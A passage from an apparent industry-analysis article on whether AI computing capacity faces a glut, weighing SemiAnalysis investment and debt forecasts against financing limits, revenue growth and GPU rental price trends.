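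Paying for the growth that SemiAnalysis forecasts would also take far more revenue than the industry had in 2026. Spread over six years, the $2 trillion invested in 2028 alone would add about $333 billion to yearly depreciation, more than three times the roughly $100 billion a year that AI computing outside China was bringing in in early 2026. The actual depreciation would be lower, because some of the money pays for buildings that last much longer than six years. Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to reach about $7 trillion by 2029, and identify finding lenders as one of the main obstacles.

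The strongest argument against a glut is that lenders may refuse to finance neoclouds, which would then order fewer GPUs, so the forecast supply would never reach the market. Revenue can also grow very quickly, as Anthropic's did in early 2026. November's price falls followed much larger increases, and unsold servers don't lower rents until they have a site with power.

Tighter credit would raise rents only slowly, because it would stop new clusters from being built while the GPUs already installed kept running. After the shortage of 2023, one-year H100 rents fell for more than two years even though demand for AI kept growing. If demand slows in 2027, rents could stay low well into 2028, when the capacity that suppliers are now building for Feynman starts to arrive.
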